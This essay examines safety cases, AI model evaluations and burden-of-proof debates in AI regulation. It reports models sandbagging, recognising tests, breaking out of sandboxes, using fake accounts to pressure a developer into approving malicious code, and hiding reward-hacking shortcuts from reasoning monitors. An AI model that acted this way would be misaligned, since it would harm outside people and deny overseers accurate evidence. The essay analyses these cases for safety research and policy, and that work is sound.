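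For the second half, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false, the same comparison that determines how much an absence of evidence should count. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's own tasks. They found weak support for the more important claim that it lacked the abilities needed to do harm in deployment.

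They gave several reasons why tests of behaviour could not carry the argument alone:

- The tests recorded what the model did on particular tasks, whereas the claim was about what it was unable to do.
- The model might have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call "sandbagging", and DeepMind had not ruled this out.
- The stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested, and the tests of situational awareness covered a narrow range.
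- A deployed model may have tools and accumulated information that it lacked in the tests.

Industries such as aviation and nuclear power always ask for evidence about how a company develops and supervises its products, as well as product tests.

The sandbagging objection is less serious for a weak model than for a strong one. A model would already need considerable stealth and situational awareness to fail a stealth test on purpose without anyone noticing, so sandbagging may be an unlikely explanation for a 2025 model's poor results. It becomes more plausible as models improve, so the same result is weaker evidence about each new generation. Developers are also trying to increase some of these abilities because they make products more useful. Barrett and colleagues wanted DeepMind to say what behaviour would make its safety case invalid.

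The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research. They judged it by the standards for a deployment decision, which is harsh if it was only research. They described its shortcomings as typical of the field. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the main text of the review contains no reply to the criticisms.

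### What "low" means

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) built a full argument from eight numbered claims about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals or behaves in ways people did not intend. Anthropic claimed, for instance, that its models were unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that its precautions would probably prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment it knew about, and that it had considered the right threats.

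One of the eight claims is that severe hidden misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Anthropic based this on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it designed training to go wrong, a review of how it trained the new models, and tests of those models. It rated misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" on each of these grounds, so its overall conclusion is stronger than the one it drew from any single ground.

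Combining several pieces of evidence is legitimate if they are independent. Two that each cut the odds of danger tenfold would together cut them a hundredfold. But if Claude models had been recognising tests and behaving better in them, both experience with earlier models and tests of the new ones would look more reassuring than they should. Anthropic listed this possibility among the report's limitations. The report also included Claude's review of the assessment, which might catch errors but is hardly independent.

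In 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because the incidents in hacking tests had made the company less certain. It is a good sign that new evidence changed the rating. In November, Anthropic gave the new Claude Mythos 5.2 the same rating, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

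In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the card's account of alignment risk a "delta", an update to an earlier assessment. Updating saves a lot of work when a company releases a new model every few weeks, but any mistake in the original assessment carries over. NASA's managers also judged each launch largely by comparison with earlier ones.

### When a model recognises the test

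A clean test result is reassuring only if the model would have behaved the same way in real use. Suppose a test would expose 95% of dangerous models that mistake it for real use, and a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. If all dangerous models mistake the test for real use, a clean result would lower that estimate to about 1.2%. If half of them recognise the test and behave well, the test exposes only 47.5% of dangerous models, and a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 12%.

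Repeating the test would barely help, because a model that recognised it once will probably recognise it again. Even if repetition exposed every dangerous model that did not recognise the test, the tester's belief would still be about 11%. She would need a test the models could not recognise, or a different kind of evidence.

Anthropic tries to measure how often its models' recognition that they are being tested affects what they do. An AI investigator examines signals inside the model during a test, and an AI judge then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice. In one set of automated tests, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored above the cut-off, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company offered little or no estimate of how this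 recognition changed the model's behaviour.

The objection is fair, because the 43% could include different things. A model that suspects a test might behave better, but it might also take a risk it would otherwise avoid because it believes nothing is real. In the tests that mistakenly had internet access, the instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation. Recognizing a test could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

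Help Net Security also reported results from a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Compared with other recent Claude models, its output more often included suspicions that it was being tested. Anthropic said this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

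A 43% recognition rate could not explain so large an improvement. Even if Mythos 5.2 had recognised 43% of the scenarios as tests and behaved well in all of those only for that reason, it would have misbehaved in just 5.4% of the others. For the true rate to be 39%, recognition would have to prevent the behaviour in about 92% of the cases where it would otherwise occur. But the 43% comes from different tests, and some tests are easier to recognise than others. The sandbox result is therefore good evidence of some improvement, but weaker evidence of its size.

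The same question arises in a dispute over an earlier model, Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access deliberately switched on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions affected real people and organisations outside the test in nine of the 43 runs. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because they recognised the test. Further clean results from similar tests would not settle the disagreement, because either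 explanation would lead us to expect them.

### When the evidence disappears but the behaviour does not

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other AI systems can read it for signs of trouble. Several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally weakened one of these properties. During one training run, a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts was also applied to its written reasoning. A shortcut here is an unwanted way to get a high score, such as altering a program's tests instead of fixing the program.

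Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of shortcuts in its answers became 26% more common. Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had grown by about a quarter.

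Google also had a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the process that scored the model. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the change. The percentages come from one small training run that Google did not use for any released model, so they may not apply elsewhere.

The written reasoning was still useful at the end of the run, since the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts. A monitor who knew this could correct for the rest by dividing the estimated rate of shortcuts by the share that gets noticed, as with the rule of three. The danger is that the monitor does not know how far that share has fallen. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

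### From tests to real use

The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in practice. One cause is that some models can distinguish tests from real use. Another is that customers use a model for purposes nobody tested and connect it to tools and data the testers did not have.

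The gap can also make a model look worse than it is. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. The result of nine runs in 43 is therefore better read as evidence of what the model may do if the safeguards fail, not as an estimate of how often customers of those models would see such behaviour.

As Lee and colleagues note, a business that builds on someone else's model may not control when the supplier updates it. The gap can therefore widen without warning.

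Tests before release may still come after use has begun, because developers first use new models inside their own companies, often to write software or help with research. DeepMind's safety case was about internal use, but Barrett and colleagues could not tell whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and services such as Search and Android. Anthropic's Risk Report describes a review before internal use begins, which is the right time if a model could do serious harm without ever reaching a customer.

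### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders have usually had to judge a developer's claims from whatever it chose to show them. One example is METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), explain that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They could assess whether the argument followed from the evidence Anthropic described, but not whether the description was accurate or complete.

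Anthropic announced a different arrangement on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

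METR wrote its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, with access to a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data from Anthropic. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR could say whether it had done so and whether the missing material was important to the conclusions, so readers at least know when they are not seeing all the evidence.

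The review appeared 16 weeks after the date it covered. Anthropic had released two newer models by then, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 four days later. An evaluator who works inside the company all year could comment sooner, ideally while managers can still change their minds about a release.

Evaluators with this access can compare a company's public statements with its internal records, look at models before release, and ask for transcripts that nobody has examined. Asking for transcripts may be useful even before the evaluators read them, since Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing files for METR. Six people each reading one transcript a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 450 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic searched. Evaluators would therefore have to rely on samples and on AI systems that search for problems but may miss some.

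METR's staff also can't learn from being inside Anthropic how a model would behave if it never suspected it was being tested. They may be able to study the model's internal signals or compare tests with records of real use, but these methods are still imperfect. The comparison with bank examiners is limited too, because those examiners usually work for a regulator that can order a bank to change course. METR has no such legal power over Anthropic, so the company would still decide whether to release a model even if METR's staff concluded it was too dangerous.

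## Who must prove what in AI law and policy

METR cannot stop Anthropic from releasing a model, but a government can if the law gives it the power. For products that might be dangerous, lawmakers usually either allow them by default until the government shows they are harmful, or prohibit them by default until the maker shows they are safe. American law long took the first approach to industrial chemicals and the second to new medicines. Most rules for AI fall somewhere in between.

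### Chemicals: on sale until somebody shows harm

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 put the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in charge of industrial chemicals. Companies could keep selling the roughly 62,000 chemicals already in use. Before making a new one, a company had to give the EPA 90 days' notice, but it did not have to test the chemical. If the EPA did not object in time, the company could go ahead. The agency estimated that only about 15% of these notices included any health or safety test data.

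The EPA could require tests, but it usually had to show first that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, so it needed some evidence of danger before it could ask for more. To restrict a chemical, it also had to choose the least burdensome measure that would work. The agency banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, after ten years of preparation and decades after doctors learned that asbestos causes cancer. An appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the EPA had not properly considered milder measures.

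In the Act's first 40 years, the EPA restricted only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals. That is poor evidence that the others were safe, because the law made it hard to find out whether they were.

Congress reformed the Act in 2016. The EPA must now rule on every new chemical before a company can make it, and must impose restrictions if it has too little information to judge the risk. It can order tests without first showing a risk, and it no longer has to find the least burdensome measure. In 2024 it ordered a phased ban on the only type of asbestos still imported into the country. The old default still applies to chemicals that were already on sale, which stay on the market while the EPA evaluates them a few at a time.

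### Medicines: off the market until the maker shows safety

American drug makers have had to show that new medicines are safe since 1938. In 1937, a company had sold an antibacterial drug dissolved in a poisonous solvent, killing more than 100 people. But the 1938 law let a company start selling a drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within 60 days, so a drug could go on sale because officials had been too busy to review it.

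The sedative thalidomide exposed this weakness. The German company Grünenthal began selling it in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Grünenthal promoted the drug as unusually safe, partly because even huge doses did not kill laboratory animals, but it had not established whether the drug could harm a fetus. By the time the company withdrew thalidomide in West Germany in November 1961, it had caused severe malformations, often of the arms and legs, in an estimated 10,000 or more babies.

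The malformations thalidomide caused took four years to be linked to the drug, even though they were severe and easy to see. Mothers had taken the tablets months before giving birth, and most doctors saw only a case or two. Such malformations are normally so rare that a cluster of them stood out. If thalidomide had only somewhat increased the rate of a common problem, such as miscarriage, it might have appeared safe for much longer.

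In September 1960, Frances Kelsey at the FDA received the application to sell thalidomide. She found the evidence of safety inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60-day review period each time. After reading a report of nerve damage in British patients, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. She had no evidence that it harmed babies, but she did not need any because the company had the burden of proof. Officials in Britain and West Germany could not have done the same, because neither country then required makers to prove that a drug was safe before selling it. However, the American company had already given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely supervised trials, and at least 17 affected babies were born in the United States.

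Congress tightened the law in 1962. A company now has to show that its drug works and get the FDA's explicit approval, whereas before it could sell the drug if the FDA didn't object. Proof of benefit matters for safety too, because a risk that would be unacceptable in a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer drug.

### California and Europe

Most AI systems fall under the permissive default. Nobody had to approve Air Canada's chatbot before it went online, and the tribunal got involved only after Jake Moffatt had lost money. Lawmakers have aimed their stricter proposals mainly at the most capable models.

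SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before releasing one, its developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, a standard close to the engineer's definition of safety. But no official would have had to approve the release, so the developer would have judged its own evidence first, and the state's attorney general could have sued it later.

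Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and a year later signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report on each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. A company can still release a model after publishing an alarming assessment of it, as long as the company follows its own plan.

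SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. This could deter a company from calling a model safe when its own tests suggest otherwise. It may be less effective against the cautious claim that testers "found no sign" of a danger, because the state would have to show that the claim misled people.

The European Union's AI Act puts the burden of proof on developers in some cases but not in others. It bans a few practices. Makers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, will have to show that their systems meet certain requirements before selling them, though they can often do the assessment themselves. An amendment postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Developers of the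 most capable general-purpose models must already assess and reduce serious risks, but they do not need permission to release a model.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can act before an accident happens, but it needs grounds for concern to restrict a model, so a model will probably stay on sale if nobody can tell whether it is dangerous.

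### Washington in 2026

US policy on releasing AI models is formally permissive. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most advanced models before release. The order expressly disclaims any authority to require a licence, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The government gets 30 days to review a model. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, but the White House postponed signing it over concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness.

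Several observers think the arrangement is less voluntary than it looks. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. The White House finalised its framework for testing models in August but had not published it by mid-October, so outsiders could not know which models it covered. Under a licensing system with secret rules, the public cannot tell what, if anything, a developer had to prove.

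OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. Each is due to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, so a company could keep every promise and release several models before an auditor reports on any of them.

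Members of Congress have proposed going further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None was law in early December. They differ most in what would happen to a model whose danger nobody had established:

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | If nobody knows whether a model is dangerous |
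|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer would have judged whether the risk was unreasonable, and might have had to defend that judgement in court. |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | The developer may release it but must publish its assessment. |
| EU AI Act, most capable models | In force, with Commission powers since August | The developer may release it after assessing and reducing the risks. The Commission can investigate. |
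| Executive Order 14409 | In force, formally voluntary | The developer may release it, at least on paper. |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | The developer could release it unless the government blocked it. |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The developer could release it if it met government standards and the Commerce Secretary did not block it. |
| MONITOR Act | Introduced on 3 December | The developer would have to wait for approval. |

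Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to the law on medicines, because a model would stay off the market until a regulator approved it. Yet Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before even internal use, whereas the MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to check them. Their ranking is reasonable, because requiring approval adds little protection if poor checks let dangerous models pass.

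The SAFE AI Act's sponsors describe its aim in terms a safety engineer would recognise. Celeste Maloy, the Republican among them, said that companies should be able to "show they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). But most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, and Anthropic released three new versions of its models between September and November 2026 alone.

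Other proposals would set different conditions. In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days later, a coalition of advocacy groups asked senators, in a letter published by ARI (2026), to have the government rather than the companies set binding standards, and to leave states free to go further. In October, a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked to the press. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill could make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model.

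### Whether costly rules need evidence of harm

Opponents of SB 1047 objected that nobody had shown the harms it was meant to prevent. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects and criticises several versions of this argument. In a 2024 letter to Newsom, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Newsom wrote in his veto message that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

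Lofgren described the record fairly. A writer in Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, supported rules like those in SB 1047 but conceded that AI had not yet helped amateurs design biological weapons or carry out catastrophic cyberattacks. The writer replied that people should hope never to have such evidence, just as they hope never to learn about nuclear winter by living through one. Newsom partly agreed and said California could not afford to wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He and the bill's supporters therefore disagreed less about whether to act early than about what evidence should come first.

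Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued that governments should keep to existing law until they understand the marginal risk of AI compared with existing computer systems. This approach would avoid rules that make AI developers responsible for dangers that search engines already create. It also favours existing law whenever nobody has measured the marginal risk, and the developers are best able to measure it. Before 2016, the EPA was in a similar position because it needed evidence of risk before it could order a company to look for more.

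In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more general objection. They argued that estimating the probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because we have "no past data to calibrate our predictions", and concluded that governments should not base policy on such guesses. The objection is serious because forecasters cannot check their estimates against a record of past AI catastrophes.

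But the same lack of data makes it just as hard to show that the risk is low. Engineers cannot call a risk acceptable if nobody can estimate it, so it may be impossible to show either that a system is dangerous or that it is safe. The law still has to allow or forbid companies to build it in the meantime. Narayanan and Kapoor's position rests partly on the view that a government should have good reasons before it restricts what people do. Many people share that view, but it is a principle about the burden of proof and does not follow from the absence of data.

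Some of these arguments concern harms that are much easier to study than an unprecedented catastrophe. Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, said that there had not been "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI and called rules against it a solution in search of a problem. Researchers can test that statement if, for example, the owner of a hiring system lets them compare how it treats similar applicants from different groups.

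### Why the available evidence may be biased

Casper and colleagues agree that policy needs evidence. But they argue that the existing evidence is skewed, so a government that waits for evidence will neglect some risks more than others.

Bing Chat, which Microsoft launched in February 2023, sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong, although other developers could have learned from one. Companies also have a legal reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote lawyers who warn that an engineer's email about a design fault may later help someone suing the company. If engineers follow that advice, a company can truthfully say that it has no written evidence of a danger.

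Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but the same model may still associate the group with worse jobs or personal qualities. A policymaker who looked only at the insults would think the problem was nearly solved. Unprecedented harms don't appear in the record until they happen.

AI researchers may be biased too. Casper and colleagues cite a survey of computer science professors, which found that a large majority had worked for a big technology company or received money from one. These ties could affect which questions researchers ask, though they do not make the findings wrong. Casper and colleagues also criticise a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, for not disclosing that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI companies.

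These biases point in different directions. A researcher who warns of disaster may attract grants and attention, and a company may exaggerate how powerful its model is to impress investors. Casper and colleagues say much more about pressures to understate harm. Their argument about secrecy is the strongest, because developers hold most of the evidence about their own models and choose what to reveal.

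### How far the comparison with tobacco holds

To show how the demand for evidence can delay action, Casper and colleagues print three similar-sounding statements with the names and subjects removed, and ask readers to guess which one is about AI. In one, a cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In another, a physicist argued against action on climate change in 1990. The third, about AI, is from Lofgren's letter.

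That similarity proves little, because people say such things both when the evidence is weak and when they want others to think it is. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning the sweetener saccharin after it caused bladder tumours in rats. The industry, which stood to lose money from the ban, objected that the evidence did not apply to people. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Later research found that the industry was right, because the tumours developed in a way specific to rats, and Congress dropped the label in 2000.

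There was also more evidence in the tobacco case. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had reviewed thousands of studies and concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men and raised their risk about tenfold. The doctor who asked Congress for evidence was dismissing a large body of it. In 2024 nobody could point to comparable evidence that AI would cause mass casualties, so Lofgren was describing a real gap.

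The ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a better match. In 1974 two chemists predicted that gases used in spray cans would damage it, and the United States banned most such sprays in 1978, before anyone had detected the damage. The prediction was right, and in 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. But the prediction rested on chemical reactions that scientists could study in a laboratory, and no theory of how an AI catastrophe would happen is as well tested.

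The comparison with tobacco is most convincing on who had the evidence. Cigarette companies publicly promised research in 1954 and then spent decades concealing what they knew. The coalition that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 made a similar accusation, that AI companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. But AI developers also publish some of their own failures. Anthropic, for example, reported that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Some developers have also asked for regulation. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) wrote, "I'm glad that the biggest AI companies are clamoring for regulation." Tobacco companies did nothing like this in 1965, although a company can ask for regulation and still lobby for a weak version of it.

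The history of tobacco is a good reason to make companies disclose what they know, but a much weaker reason to ban or restrict a particular model, because dishonesty about one product does not show that another is dangerous.

The hacking incidents of 2026 have changed this debate by giving people who want stricter rules intrusions into real systems to cite, as both Schiff and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors do. An opponent of strict rules could correctly reply that these incidents killed nobody, but the claim that there is no evidence of AI models acting outside their developers' control is out of date.

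### Rules that produce evidence

The two sides of the dispute agree on more than their slogans suggest. The 2024 article on evidence-based policy calls for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, meaning costly rules that are hard to undo. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with AI. They contrast these with process rules, which govern how developers go about their work. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule.

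Casper and colleagues argue that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules now. They list 15 goals a government could pursue without first deciding which risks are real, including independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. They judged that in February 2025 the EU fully met nine of these goals and the United States only one. None of the seven places they reviewed let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, a practice they think would reward the more careful companies.

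All seventeen people who wrote the 2024 article, including Narayanan, moved in the same direction in 2025. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more disclosure, monitor harm after release, and protect outside researchers who test models for faults from legal threats. They also acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to delay action, and this time they disclosed their own business ties. Fei-Fei Li, one of the seventeen, also helped lead the expert report that Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Newsom then signed SB 53, which consists mostly of process rules.

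Governments face what the *International AI Safety Report* calls an "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may impose useless measures, but if they wait for better evidence, they may leave people unprotected. Process rules ease the dilemma because they do less harm if they turn out to be mistaken. An unnecessary disclosure law, for example, wastes some staff time at companies.

Casper and colleagues may be too optimistic when they say the cost is practically negligible if a few companies have to do paperwork that regulators never intended for them. That may be true of registering a model, but a small developer could find an independent risk assessment expensive. Paperwork can also reassure people who should be worried, as the Nimrod's safety case did. And evidence only protects people if someone has the power and the will to act on it. If an auditor found that a model was dangerous,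 SB 53 would not by itself stop the company from releasing it.

The writer in Transformer favoured deciding in advance how to act on the evidence, through "if-then commitments". In these, a company or government promises to take certain precautions if a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, if a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer would have to stop determined attackers from getting such advice from it. People who disagree about whether AI will ever be that dangerous can still agree on this rule, because it imposes little burden if the ability never appears.

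An if-then commitment, which requires precautions once a test finds that a model has a dangerous ability, depends on the quality of that test. If the testers ask poor questions, or the model recognises the test and underperforms, the precautions will not come into force, and everyone will treat the model as harmless. Anthropic avoided this problem with Claude Opus 4 by adding safeguards once it could no longer rule out the danger. A law could do the same by requiring precautions unless the developer shows that its model lacks the ability.

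### What campaigners mean by "safe"

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. The signatories, who included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted the ban to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. They were asking for safety to be demonstrated, and to an unusually high standard of proof. Their two conditions resemble the two steps William Lowrance distinguished, measuring a risk and judging whether to accept it.

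A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would instead ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Even strong evidence of safety would not lift the ban unless Congress changed the law. Someone could support the ban because they think no proof of safety could ever be good enough, or because they do not want superintelligence even if it is safe.

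In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), the complaint is that Anthropic warns of the dangers of self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised the company for dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. They based their case on Anthropic's plans and promises, without having to show that its models had injured anyone. They therefore rejected the idea that a company is safe as long as nobody has recorded harm from its products.

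A "safe company" is harder to define than a safe product. How careful a company is does not determine whether its product is dangerous. Engineers still have reason to consider a company's conduct, because it may be some of the best evidence available about new and rare dangers. But the statement's signatories included both people who want AI to advance faster and people who want it to slow down, so they probably did not all have the same standard in mind.

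On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

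On its face, this proposal treats safety as something to be demonstrated and puts the burden of proof on the developer. How much it would demand in practice depends on who decides whether the safeguards are adequate. If companies decide together, they share an interest in setting a standard they can all meet. OpenAI suggests measuring how accurately a model predicts text, which is a rough guide to its general ability but not to its danger. Two models that predict text equally well could pose very different risks if one can use a bank account and the other can only answer questions.

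### What it costs to demand proof

S. J. Green ran research at British American Tobacco and helped the company cast doubt on the dangers of smoking, but he later regretted it. Casper and colleagues quote his conclusion that a "demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". He was right about delay, but what gets delayed depends on who has to supply the proof. Requiring it from critics of tobacco delayed regulation while companies went on selling cigarettes, whereas requiring it from drug makers delays patients' access to medicines.

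Patients can die while waiting for a drug to be approved. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a stricter 1962 American drug law had cut the number of new drugs reaching the market each year by more than half, with little gain in quality. Other economists disputed how much of the decline the law had caused, because the decline had begun before the law passed and had also occurred in other countries. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The FDA later introduced "accelerated approval", which lets a company sell a drug for a serious illness based on early signs, such as better blood test results, if the company keeps studying whether patients actually benefit.

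Accelerated approval lowered the standard of proof without moving the burden. The company still had to supply the evidence, but it could start with less. An AI regulator could do something similar by first approving a model for a few hundred vetted users, then allowing wider use as evidence came in.

Delaying an AI model can also harm people other than its developer. A model that finds software flaws helps attackers, but it also helps the people who repair them, and a hospital may be waiting for a better diagnostic tool. If one country makes its developers wait, users may switch to a foreign competitor that has done less testing. This worry was behind the cut in government review from 90 days to 30. The shorter period matters little for automated tests, which computers can run in parallel, but it could rule out a study that might take months, such as one testing whether novices get further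 towards a weapon with the model's help.

Large companies can also supply proof more easily than small ones. Stan (2026) objects in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that big developers had read the White House's unpublished rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Publishing the rules would remove that advantage, but large companies would still have hundreds of staff to prepare the evidence.

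The most serious problem arises when the law asks for proof that nobody can supply. No developer can prove that a model will never cause a catastrophe, any more than *Challenger*'s engineers could prove that the booster would fail. Outside reviewers found that DeepMind's unusually clear argument that its model could not scheme gave only weak support for its main claim. A regulator who demanded certainty would have to refuse every powerful model. Some supporters of that demand may want this result, but they should then argue openly for a ban. If pressed to approve something, the regulator might instead accept weak evidence and call it proof, and the public would then hear that the model was "proven safe".

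The alternative is to say how much evidence is enough, and to let the answer depend on what a mistake would cost. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would do harm H, and that holding back a safe one would lose benefits worth D. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, a regulator who wants to minimise the expected loss should approve it only when

p × H < (1 − p) × D

If the harm would be 20 times as large as the lost benefit, she should approve the model only if she thinks the chance of danger is below about 4.8%. If the harm would be only four times as large, the limit is 20%. The manager of the online shop put the chance that her system was dangerous at 18.5% after a poor search found nothing, and at 1.2% after a good one did. Either search would be enough for approval under the 20% limit, but only the good one would be enough under the 4.8% limit.

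For the worst dangers, nobody knows p or H well enough to put much trust in such a calculation. The formula also assumes that the regulator decides only once. In practice she may be able to reverse some approvals, which makes them less risky. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can withdraw it within hours, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Evidence that is enough to approve the chatbot could therefore be too little to approve releasing a model for download.
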